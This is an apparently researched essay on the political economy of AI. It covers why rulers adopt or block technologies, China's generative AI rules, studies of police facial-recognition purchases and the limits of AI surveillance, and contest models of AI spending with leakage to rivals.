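Rulers often have income that doesn't depend on new technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson model this income as a fixed rent R that the ruler receives each period, but only while in office, so R makes survival more important relative to growth.

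Suppose μ is 0.07 in the example above. The ruler survives with probability 57% after adopting and 61% after blocking. If only taxes count, adoption is worth slightly more, 0.627 against 0.61. If the fixed rents are worth as much as taxes on the present economy, adoption is worth 0.57 × 2.1 = 1.197 and blocking 0.61 × 2 = 1.22, so the ruler blocks.

In the contest model, a larger stake made a government spend more on AI, but in this model it can make a ruler refuse AI even when it is free. The results are consistent because in both models a ruler with more to lose does more to survive. That can mean buying a technology or banning it, depending on whom the technology helps.

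An educated workforce makes rulers more willing to adopt new technology because it raises the income the technology brings, whereas fixed rents make them less willing. But educated people may also organise against the ruler more easily, so the replacement effect can discourage spending on schools too. New rulers adopt when they take over, and each adoption raises output relative to the fixed rents. Output eventually reaches a level at which all later rulers prefer to adopt, unless they would block even without the rents, but this could take a very long time.

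A foreign threat gives a ruler a reason not to block a technology, because a backward country is easier to invade. Suppose a neighbour becomes dangerous, and the ruler has an 80% chance of avoiding invasion after blocking the technology and an 88% chance after adopting it. At μ = 0.1, blocking was worth 0.70 and adopting 0.66 without the threat. Multiplying by the chance of avoiding invasion gives 0.56 for blocking and 0.58 for adopting, so the ruler now adopts. At μ = 0.2, the ruler still blocks, because blocking is worth 0.80 and adopting 0.68.

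In this version of the model, a foreign threat can raise the value of adopting the technology relative to blocking it by at most α, here 10%. That is enough to make rulers who were nearly indifferent adopt it. A ruler who greatly fears domestic opponents will keep blocking it unless it makes a large difference to the country's defences.

### The nineteenth-century cases

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to industrialisation. The table gives the figures they use for manufacturing output per person, estimated by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

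| Country | Rulers' position, according to Acemoglu and Robinson | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Entrenched, with limited rents | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | Strong competition, with limited rents | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Germany | Entrenched from the 1850s | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | Insecure, with large rents | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | Insecure, with large rents | 6 | 8 | 20 |
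| Japan | Under foreign threat from the 1850s | 7 | 7 | 20 |

Britain's landed aristocracy contributed little to the industrial revolution but did not resist it. The aristocracy gave up power gradually, through voting reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the House of Lords protected its interests until the early twentieth century. Many aristocrats also had money in trade, so they shared in the gains.

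Germany's landowners were more hostile to industry at first. Prussian officials distrusted the railways and mainly wanted industry useful to the army. In the 1850s the landowners began to ally with industrialists, and after Germany unified, Prussia's conservative elite could block national laws it disliked. With their power secure, the landowners stopped obstructing industry.

Acemoglu and Robinson discuss the American case most fully in the 2002 version, noting that 50 to 80 percent of white men could vote on the eve of independence, compared with 10 to 15 percent of men in Britain. American politicians could easily lose the next election, and they competed by offering voters tariffs and subsidised railways.

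Russia built only one railway line during the reign of Nicholas I, from 1825 to 1855. His government worried that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would help them travel. Defeat in the Crimean War convinced his successor, Alexander II, that backwardness was more dangerous, and he built railways and freed the serfs. Industrialisation then brought the unrest that Nicholas's government had feared, culminating in the revolution of 1905. Austria also delayed, building its first railway only after Francis I died in 1835 and vigorously supporting industry only after the revolution of 1848.

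Japan's rulers had restricted foreign trade for generations when an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Japan then industrialised in a way that kept the new wealth close to the state. The government abolished the powers of the great lords, who had been its main domestic rivals, and left much of industry to a few families with close ties to it. Besides blocking a technology or adopting it freely, a ruler could evidently adopt it and try to control who got rich from it.

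These histories make it plausible that some rulers blocked industry because they feared losing power, but they are much weaker evidence for the hump-shaped relationship with political competition. Nobody measured μ in any of the six countries. Acemoglu and Robinson inferred it from histories whose outcomes they already knew, and they call their interpretations "necessarily speculative".

Acemoglu and Robinson explain industrialisation after the revolutions of 1848 in two opposite ways. They think the upheaval in Germany was followed by an alliance that made the elite more secure, and therefore willing to industrialise, while in Austria-Hungary it frightened the elite into industrialising. The model can accommodate either story, so neither case tests it much. Japan is also a difficult case, because the 2002 version lists it among the countries that industrialised rapidly and the 2006 article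 lists it among those that lagged behind. Bairoch's figures put it level with Russia in 1913.

Arslanov's *Geography, institutions and the roots of global inequality* (2016) makes a similar criticism of a later book by the same authors, *Why Nations Fail* (2012), which argues that broadly shared political and economic power is what makes countries rich. He finds a systematic bias in how the book interprets historical cases, and says current historical research contradicts some of its claims. The book's thesis is different from that of the earlier work, but it relies on the same method of fitting a theory to selected histories.

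### Does AI weaken or strengthen the incumbent?

In the model, adopting a technology never makes a ruler harder to remove. That assumption was reasonable for railways and factories, which governments could not easily reserve for their own use, but it fails for some kinds of AI. A system that identifies protesters from camera footage adds to the ruler's advantage, which corresponds to a γ below 1 in the model. The condition for blocking then never holds, so the ruler adopts the technology at every level of political competition.

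AI therefore has no single γ, and a government can treat its applications differently. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes effects in both directions. His essay is about a worst case in which AI matches human workers, so it is better evidence of what rulers might fear than of what will happen.

Several of those effects would weaken an incumbent. If a few companies controlled the best AI, they could spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, or refuse to supply people and countries they disliked. Carvalho compares such a refusal to a national strike. Job losses would cut income tax revenue just as more people needed welfare payments, and the government might have to bargain with the AI companies for money. He also recalls that the industrial revolution created a threat of socialist revolution, and that Western governments kept the machines and placated the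 opposition with pensions, public education and other parts of the welfare state.

Other effects would strengthen whoever is in charge. AI surveillance makes dissent riskier, and personalised entertainment might distract people from politics. Carvalho's most original argument is that AI could weaken workers' leverage over elites. Elites have historically put up with democracy and paid for schools and hospitals partly because they needed healthy, skilled and cooperative people to run factories and fight wars. If AI and robots could do that work, a strike or a riot would harm the elite much less. Mass unemployment might then make people angrier while leaving them less able to act on their anger.

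It is hard to say which set of effects would be stronger, and much depends on whether the technology stays expensive. Carvalho thinks the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, made it more likely that AI companies would have little market power. Such companies would threaten governments less, although he expects that elites could still do without workers.

Carvalho doubts that Western governments will slow AI down, because they are competing with China and have promised pensions and healthcare that they can't afford without faster growth. He cites a US Treasury estimate of $79.5 trillion in unfunded obligations over 75 years. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, these governments face a foreign threat and voters who will punish them for a stagnant economy, and both make blocking less attractive.

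Carvalho expects governments to draw AI companies closer instead, by financing them, guarding their secrets and limiting competition among them. Japan's rulers did something similar with their industrial families. A government that fears independent AI companies might therefore spend more public money on AI, since owning part of an industry is one way to stop it from becoming a rival. But Carvalho warns that the companies could also gain a hold over the state.

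### China's restrictions on generative AI

China is the best-documented case of a government restricting AI partly for political reasons. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The draft required output to embody "core socialist values" and barred content that subverted state power, Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. The next month, a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping called for better governance of AI and for safeguarding "political security", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023).

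The draft required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, a standard that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars objected publicly, and technology companies lobbied in private. The final version, issued that July, only required companies to take effective measures towards these goals, and The Decoder reported that it dropped the threatened fines of up to 100,000 yuan ($14,027).

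The final rules kept the core political restrictions. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, according to the translation published by the law firm Sidley (2023). The controls also delayed Chinese companies. According to McKay's *China Issues Rules for Generative AI, Mandating Adherence to 'Socialist Values'*, the government had not yet let any of them offer a service similar to ChatGPT to the general public when the final rules came out, eight months after ChatGPT's release.

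This blocking was narrow. Lexis China's text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* exempts organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so an army laboratory or a ministry could carry on as before. China's leaders have restricted what chatbots can tell citizens while planning a national network of data centres, which is consistent if they fear what chatbots might say and expect to control the data centres.

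China's more recent AI rules follow the same pattern. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that Beijing considers AI crucial to the country's economic and military future but fears it could destabilise society. One worry is that chatbots' answers will lead people to question the party's rule. According to Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, in November 2025 the government formalised requirements that companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data and that chatbots pass an ideological test before release.

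China has also acted against technology companies that were becoming rich and independent. Between 2020 and 2022 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. State entities took board seats at some technology firms. This looks like the replacement effect, but Carnegie also mentions a campaign against inequality and a drive for self-reliance, and democracies fine monopolists too. The generative AI rules are better evidence of political fear because they name subversion, though they also include ordinary bans on pornography, discrimination and false information.

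China's restrictions have varied over time, which makes the country a useful test of the model. According to Carnegie, China tightens control when its leaders feel technologically strong and loosens it when they feel behind. The crackdown on technology companies came when many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. China loosened control after ChatGPT had shown otherwise and the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this pattern, since a foreign threat gives rulers more to lose by blocking a technology.

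The economy deteriorated at the same time. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, protests broke out against pandemic lockdowns, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. A government worried about jobs might have relaxed the rules even without an American lead.

DeepSeek's success has since restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese AI, while the economy has stayed weak. Carnegie describes this as the first time since 2017 that confidence and the economy have moved in opposite directions. If foreign competition was the main reason China loosened its controls, they should now tighten, but if the weak economy was the main reason, they should stay loose. So far China has done some of each, making chatbots pass stricter political checks while urging local governments to put AI into critical infrastructure faster.

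## When AI helps rulers keep control at home

A ruler who fears domestic opponents has a reason to invest in surveillance AI. If rulers buy AI to stay in power, they should buy more when their opponents become more threatening, even if AI has become no more valuable for other uses. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing this prediction, using facial recognition purchases in China in the 2010s. It also examines whether the purchases reduced unrest and how the contracts affected the companies that won them.

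### What Chinese police bought after unrest

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. To track purchases, they searched 2,997,105 Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. About one in seven of these companies had won a contract from a public security agency, such as a police department or a border control unit. In a 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

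The study follows 344 prefectures, the administrative areas just below provinces. In an average quarter, a prefecture had 2.4 unrest events and signed 1.7 public security contracts for facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI contracts rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or only about one extra contract for every 27 extra events. Purchases rose slightly before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest that had already happened.

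Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have more disputes over land and more officials who like new technology. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to address this problem. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the police want facial recognition. If purchases also follow unrest that depended on the weather, a hidden common cause is much less likely.

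Economists call this an instrumental variable strategy. The first step predicts unrest from the weather. The second relates purchases only to the predicted unrest, which leaves out unrest that came from the city's growth or politics. Beraja and colleagues started with 18 weather measures, including rain, wind, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure called LASSO to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Good weather doesn't start a protest if nobody has a grievance, so they also accounted for whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day.

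With this method, the effect on purchases was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, nearly twice the figure from the simple comparison. But these estimates come from one random split of the data. Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation with 100 different splits and got a median of 0.24, so the lower figure is safer. Weather might also affect purchases in other ways, such as when a flood damages the local economy, but allowing for local income and government revenue made almost no difference.

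The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks. Beraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the purchases changed policing and weren't just for show. The growth in AI contracts therefore overstates the growth in total spending on control, because some of the AI replaced patrols.

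The contest model predicts that the stronger side will spend more when a challenge grows. The Chinese police are far stronger than any local protest movement, so by this model they should spend more when protests grow. The evidence fits that prediction, but it covers purchases by local officials, whose superiors judge them partly on keeping order, rather than decisions by the national leadership.

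### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues measured how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it, and whether it rose less in prefectures with more police AI. Simply comparing levels of unrest would be misleading, because the prefectures with the most unrest buy the most AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in the unrest predicted from the weather went with an increase of 0.92 in actual unrest. One more standard deviation of police AI cut this effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. Police AI and cameras together cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, perhaps because police can't make much use of hours of footage they can't search.

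AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference to unrest, so police AI wasn't simply a sign of a modern, competent local government. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. Unlike the weather, a prefecture's stock of AI is not random, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have had more informants or paid off more protesters. The main estimate has only borderline statistical significance, though it becomes clearer after adjusting for population. GDELT also counts only reported unrest, so police who used AI to keep protests out of the news would seem to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not suppressed reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds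 of event.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026) that recorded dissent in China has kept rising while surveillance has expanded. They concede that it might have risen faster without the surveillance. Unpaid wages and seized land can bring more people onto the streets even if AI makes each protest harder to organise. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to China's political stability, not that it is the main source.

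"AI-tocracy" describes a cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve AI. But if unrest leads to purchases and the purchases reduce unrest, the regime should eventually buy less. For the cycle to continue, the contracts have to help companies make AI better or cheaper.

### How police contracts help commercial AI

Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced more commercial software after taking on police work, even though the two compete for engineers' time. They tracked companies before and after their first public security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had produced about 10 more software products than the comparison implied they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Around five of the extra products were for commercial customers, three or four were for governments,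 and the rest could be used by either. The companies had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

To test whether any government contract would have helped as much, Beraja and colleagues compared the police contractors with companies whose first contract came from a non-police buyer in a prefecture with similar unrest. The police contractors gained almost 10 more products. Adjusting for company size and contract value shrank the gap to about four, which was no longer statistically significant, although a version using unrest predicted from the weather remained significant. Beraja and colleagues consider this adjustment too strict, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. Even so, a good part of the gain may have come from the money rather than from anything special about police work.

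Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer, and those with contracts also became more likely to export. But the study covers only facial-recognition companies, so it can't show whether the police work drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

The police may also have given the companies data. An earlier study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), explains how that would help them. Facial-recognition software improves when developers train it on many images of faces from different angles. Police cameras collect more of these images than any shop or bank could, and a company that processes the footage for the police can train its software on it.

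Their model treats a company's commercial software as the product of four inputs:

commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, staff and equipment for commercial work)

The formula for government software is similar, with separate staff and equipment but the same data and tools. An engineer can't work on a police system and a retail system at the same time, but both systems can use the same footage or an algorithm trained on it.

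More government data therefore helps commercial software directly, and also indirectly if the company builds better tools for handling large datasets. But the police contract takes staff away from commercial work, and the government data may just replace private data the company already had. The net effect could be positive, zero or negative, so it had to be measured.

*Data, AI, and the State* (Beraja et al., 2022) compares companies that won police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras with companies that won them in prefectures with few. Both groups gained the money and contacts that come with a police customer, but the first probably gained more data. Over three years, the first group produced about two more commercial products than the second, a difference equal to 20% of the companies' earlier output. Its output of government software also increased. Better tools for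 managing data explained little of the gain, so most of it seems to have come from the data or the algorithms themselves.

The number of cameras is an indirect measure of how much footage each company received, which Beraja and colleagues did not observe. Police with many cameras might also give companies harder tasks or more access to other customers. Beraja and colleagues tested and rejected these explanations and several others.

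These commercial gains lower the net cost of surveillance for the country as a whole, much as better hospitals lowered the net cost of AI in the contest model. National leaders have more reason to care about these gains than a local police chief, who gets little of the benefit because the companies are often based elsewhere. Letting these companies get rich is also less risky for rulers than letting independent factory owners do so, because a company that relies on police data and contracts has a good reason to stay loyal. VoxChina describes a model in which the Chinese state's interest in surveillance aligns with promoting AI, potentially reducing citizens' privacy.

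Neither study shows that the better software led the police to buy more of it later, so the last step in the cycle is plausible but untested. According to *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), Beraja sees no contradiction between these findings and earlier research showing that democratic institutions produce more growth over time. The study identifies one way an autocracy can grow faster than it otherwise would.

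### When surveillance pays for itself

*AI-tocracy dynamics* (Gomes, 2026) models where such a cycle might lead in the long run. In the model, the government keeps political control by investing in digital surveillance. Gomes varies how authoritarian the regime is and how effective its surveillance is, then calculates the steady state that the economy eventually settles into.

A deeply authoritarian regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI if surveillance is effective. Gomes calls this a prosperous AI-tocracy. If the government is bad at extracting data from economic and social life, deeper authoritarianism goes with declines in AI technology, output and welfare.

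A toy calculation, much simpler than Gomes's model and with invented numbers, shows why effectiveness could matter so much. Suppose AI capability would grow by 2% a year without surveillance. Each 1% of national output that the government spends on surveillance takes money and engineers from other work, which lowers AI growth by one percentage point. The resulting data raises growth by e points, where e stands for effectiveness. If the government spends a% of output on surveillance, AI grows each year by

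2 + (e − 1) × a percent

| | Effective surveillance (e = 1.5) | Ineffective surveillance (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild regime (a = 2) | 3% growth | 1% growth |
| Harsh regime (a = 6) | 5% growth | 1% decline |

Whether surveillance helps or harms AI depends on whether e is above or below 1, and the effect in either direction is larger under a harsher regime. The rise in commercial software after police contracts suggests that surveillance helped facial recognition in China. But Gomes's results come from numerical examples, so they show that a prosperous AI-tocracy is possible, not that China or any other country is one.

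### How repression spoils the data

Gomes varies authoritarianism and effectiveness separately. Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, argues that the first undermines the second. (He is a political scientist, and a different person from David Yang, the economist who co-wrote the two Chinese studies.)

Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem". A censorship system learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples of them. When people fear punishment, they keep their opinions to themselves or disguise them with puns and code words, so the system has fewer good examples to learn from. This may not matter much while everyone is being careful, but in a crisis people start to write what they really think, often in words that the examples didn't include.

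*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company, so the test came close to the tools that real censors use. Accuracy fell as existing censorship and repression rose, and it fell further during political crises. Training on many more Chinese posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts on similar subjects from Twitter, where users could speak freely, improved it significantly.

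The toy calculation can include Yang's argument if e falls as repression deepens. Suppose e starts at 2 and drops by 0.2 for each 1% of output that the government spends on surveillance. AI growth then rises to 3.25% when the government spends 2.5%, returns to 2% when it spends 5%, and falls to −2.8% when it spends 8%. A government that cared only about AI would stop at a moderate level of surveillance. One that feared a revolution might go well past that point and end up with worse AI and higher costs.

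Foreign data is only a partial remedy. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist, notes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that political slang on Weibo often differs from the language people use on Western platforms, and that foreign workers struggle to decode it. Law adds that Chinese platforms still need human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Much automated censorship is also less sophisticated than the system Yang tested. Platforms generally use keyword lists, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, and a list can't block a phrase that nobody has added to it.

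The need for human reviewers affects how much a government saves by investing in AI. Law cites a Taiwanese defence institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion yuan. He thinks it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced this spending.

Yang's findings are compatible with *AI-tocracy* because the two studies concern different tasks and conditions. Citizens can hide their opinions for years but still show their faces in public, so repression doesn't deprive a facial-recognition company of training data in the same way. Beraja and colleagues also measured the response to ordinary local unrest, while Yang found the largest loss of accuracy in crises. A government could therefore have a system that handles the usual protests well and still be unprepared for a national one.

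### False alarms and missed threats

Even with good data, a system that tries to identify future opponents will make mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, start from the fact that such a system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to set the threshold above which a score counts as dangerous. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people.

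Genuine threats are rare, which makes false alarms a much worse problem. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every real threat.

The next table applies the same ratio to 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are real threats. The middle row matches their 99% accuracy, and the error rates in the other two rows are invented to show the trade-off.

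| Threshold | Innocent people flagged | Threats caught | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flags 0.1% of the innocent and 70% of threats) | 100,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Middle (1% and 99%) | 1,000,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Low (5% and 99.9%) | 5,000,000 | 999 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 290 more threats but produces 900,000 more false alarms, or about 3,100 for each additional threat. Lowering it from middle to low produces about 440,000 for each additional threat. Rulers with more at stake have reason to investigate more innocent people. A ruler who expects prison after losing power may accept the first ratio and perhaps even the second.

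False alarms also hurt rulers politically. They waste the security services' time and show people that obedience won't keep them safe. If officers check each alarm by hand, they lose much of the speed that made AI attractive. Without those checks, they may punish thousands of people who previously had no quarrel with the government.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's pandemic health codes, which marked each person green, yellow or red. A red code could keep someone at home with no clear explanation or workable appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest. Anger at the controls spread, and after nationwide demonstrations that November, the government abruptly lifted many of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

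The case shows how a rigid automated system can create opponents, but it is indirect evidence about political prediction. The codes were designed to track infection, and officials in Henan abused them deliberately, which is different from a statistical error. The economic damage from the lockdowns also gave the government a strong reason to end them.

Officials can also corrupt the data, and may hide incidents when Beijing demands stability or exaggerate them when it demands vigilance. Surveillance companies have an incentive to overstate how well their systems work. National leaders may therefore keep paying for a system because its reports look precise, even though the figures reflect what junior officials wanted them to see.

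A surveillance system that works poorly can still be worth buying if people believe it works. Citizens who think the state is watching everything will censor themselves, so the state doesn't have to watch them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this effect to fade as people see the system fail. Iran installed AI cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many kept breaking it. The cameras also failed to prevent enormous protests in January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition and foreign militias. This suggests that regimes still have to pay for soldiers after they buy surveillance AI.

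Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people whom the police already know. Their objection applies only to searching for unknown threats among millions of people. The facial-recognition systems studied in *AI-tocracy* could have reduced unrest without such a search, because police who match faces at a protest to identity records don't need to predict who will join the next one.

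### Whether language models change the picture

Both objections rest largely on older kinds of AI, and large language models weaken parts of them. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from countries with free speech. A censor who uses one therefore gets something like Yang's Twitter data without having to collect it. Yang and a co-author note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that data from democracies provides valuable information for repressive AI. A language model can also work out a new pun from the context of a post, which a keyword list can't do.

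Language models could also reduce the number of false alarms. In the middle row of the table, officers would have to check about a million innocent people. If a language model read each file first, cleared 99% of the innocent people and still flagged 99% of the real threats, officers would have about 10,000 false alarms and 980 real threats to check, which a large police force could manage. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove the trade-off, and they are right that some errors will remain. But the number of errors matters to a government deciding whether to buy the system, and that number can fall a great deal.

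The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on what people write in public, they will often make the same ones. Both will classify an angry citizen as loyal if that person posts only praise for the government. Yang argued in 2024 that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data would not be enough to solve the authoritarian data problem. That still seems right for opinions that people never express, because even a better model would have no text to analyse. During the protests of November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. A language model might recognise the gesture once it had become famous, but it would have had little information for interpreting it the first time.

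Censorship and propaganda also affect language models. Fortune (2026) reports an audit in which researchers put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to several American models. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than in English. This is convenient for a government that wants to persuade its citizens, but it makes the models less useful for finding out what citizens think, because a model may give officials a version of their own propaganda.

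Language models seem to help rulers most with interpreting coded language and sorting through alarms, and least with detecting hidden opinions. This judgement is based on how the models work, so it is much less certain than the findings on facial recognition, which are based on records of what police bought and what happened afterwards.

### From facial recognition to general AI

Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case for the AI-tocracy argument. The state runs the cameras, so it owns the best training data, and companies have to work for the police to get it. Developers of general-purpose AI get most of their text and code from the internet and depend heavily on expensive chips, and police footage would do little to improve a chatbot. Government records on health, tax or education might help specialised systems more, but the 20% gain from data-rich police contracts is a poor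 basis for estimating how much.

Beraja and colleagues expect that many technologies will not produce such a cycle. They see parallels in Soviet aerospace and in the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where regimes supported technologies that added to their power. They also mention the American defence research agency DARPA, whose military projects contributed to the internet. So state demand can help commercial technology in both autocracies and democracies, but autocracies may differ in having a greater demand for tools of political control.

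Police purchases are also a small part of what a government spends on AI. The studies help explain why a prefecture might order another facial-recognition system after a protest, but little about why China plans its national network of data centres. That network could support weapons research, factories and hospitals just as well as surveillance. To show that fear of domestic unrest drives this larger spending, researchers would need evidence that the national budget also responds to unrest.

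General-purpose AI is also harder to keep from opponents. A protester could do little with a copy of a police face database, but she can use a chatbot to write leaflets or plan a march.

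## When rivals can use the same technology

AI can strengthen a government's rivals, but a smaller public AI budget would hold back only rivals who use technology that the budget paid for. A foreign army that steals a targeting program, for example, has it only because the government funded its development. A protester who plans a march with a free chatbot would have the chatbot whatever the government spent on AI.

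### When a government's own spending leaks

Leakage, s, is the share of a government's own AI investment that also strengthens its rival. If s is 0.5, every two units the government buys give the rival one. The rival then has its own y units plus another sx, so the government's chance of winning the contest becomes

x / (x + y + sx)

The derivative of this formula is y/(y + (1 + s)x)². As before, the government should keep buying until the value of another unit has fallen to its cost:

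V · y/(y + (1 + s)x)² = c

Taking square roots and rearranging gives the best response:

x = (√(Vy/c) − y) / (1 + s)

This is the earlier best response divided by 1 + s. With V = 100, c = 1 and a rival that buys 25 units of its own, the results are:

| Leakage (s) | Government's spending | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 33% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |

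However much the government spends, its chance of winning can't exceed 1/(1 + s), which is one half with full leakage. But leakage doesn't change the point at which the government stops spending, which is still when the rival has V/c units, here 100.

A government that is already ahead has more to lose from leakage. Suppose it starts with 50 units of capability and its rival has 25, which gives it a two-in-three chance of winning. If it buys another 25 units and all of them leak to the rival, the totals become 75 and 50, and its chance falls to 60%. When a government starts with a units and its rival with y, further investment improves its odds only if s, the share that leaks, is below y/a. The leader in this example should therefore refuse any investment with leakage above 0.5, even if it's free, unless the investment has other uses.

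The table holds the rival's spending fixed. If the rival has the same stake and costs and can adjust its spending, each side spends V/(c(2 + s)²), which is 16 when s is 0.5. The government's chance of winning drops from 50% to 40%, but its payoff drops only from 25 to 24, because both sides spend less. The rival's payoff rises from 25 to 44.

How much rivals benefit from a government's AI spending also depends on what the government buys. Rivals can use almost all published research, and they can use a trained model if somebody steals it, but they can't copy a data centre over the internet. A government worried about this leakage might therefore move money from open research into data centres and classified software without cutting its total spending.

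### When everyone's spending leaks

In *Second, But Not Last*, Guerra and Parisi (2024) study a contest in which each competitor's effort can also help the others. With three equal competitors and a prize of 100, each spends 22.2 if none of their effort counts for the others, 5.6 if half of it does, and nothing if all of it does. Each competitor's payoff rises across these cases from 11.1 to 27.8 to 33.3, because they waste less on fighting over the same prize.

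They also let the competitors move in turn, with each later one benefiting from what the earlier ones did. Once leakage exceeds about 9 percent, the first to move earns less than either follower. Governments might then hold back in the hope that someone else will pay for the early research. (The article's title refers to a further claim, that moving second also beats moving last. But putting its spending levels into its own payoff formulas gives the opposite result once leakage is above about 10 percent.)

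Leakage can also leave the loser better off. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) models a contest in which each side's effort raises its own chance of winning, but leakage increases the other side's payoff rather than its odds of winning. With a prize of 100, each side spends 25 without leakage. If the loser gets a benefit worth half the winner's effort, each spends 22.2. If the winner instead gets a benefit worth half the loser's effort, each spends 28.6. A government that expects to use the winner's medical AI after losing therefore has less reason to compete than one that expects the winner to keep everything.

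### When the rival would get AI anyway

The baseline contest already covers a rival that gets AI from somewhere else, since that rival just has a larger y. Suppose free models give a rival 15 more units. The government's best response rises from 9 to 24 if the rival had 1 unit before, but falls from 21 to 16 if it had 49. A government far ahead of a domestic opposition should therefore spend more when the opposition gets AI, while a government struggling against a larger foreign power may spend less.

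The government can usually download the same free models. If two equal sides each receive 10 free units, each needs to buy only 15 instead of 25, and each is 10 better off. Free AI then replaces public spending one for one, at least until the only spending left is on things it can't replace, such as the chips needed to run the models.

The government in the table loses about 4 units of payoff if it mistakes leakage for independent adoption, or the reverse. It spends 12.5 instead of 25 if it believes that all its spending leaks when none does, and 25 instead of 12.5 if it believes that nothing leaks when everything does.

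Most evidence on the spread of AI concerns models that private companies built. For the US government, a Chinese company copying an American company's model is mainly independent adoption, because cutting the federal AI budget wouldn't stop it. Leakage, in the strict sense, is the spread of whatever capability public money adds.

### The lag of open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its owner can't take it back or see how people use it, so others have to wait at most until its release to get the same level of capability.

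*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay on an index of general capability, as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier, and the gap will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

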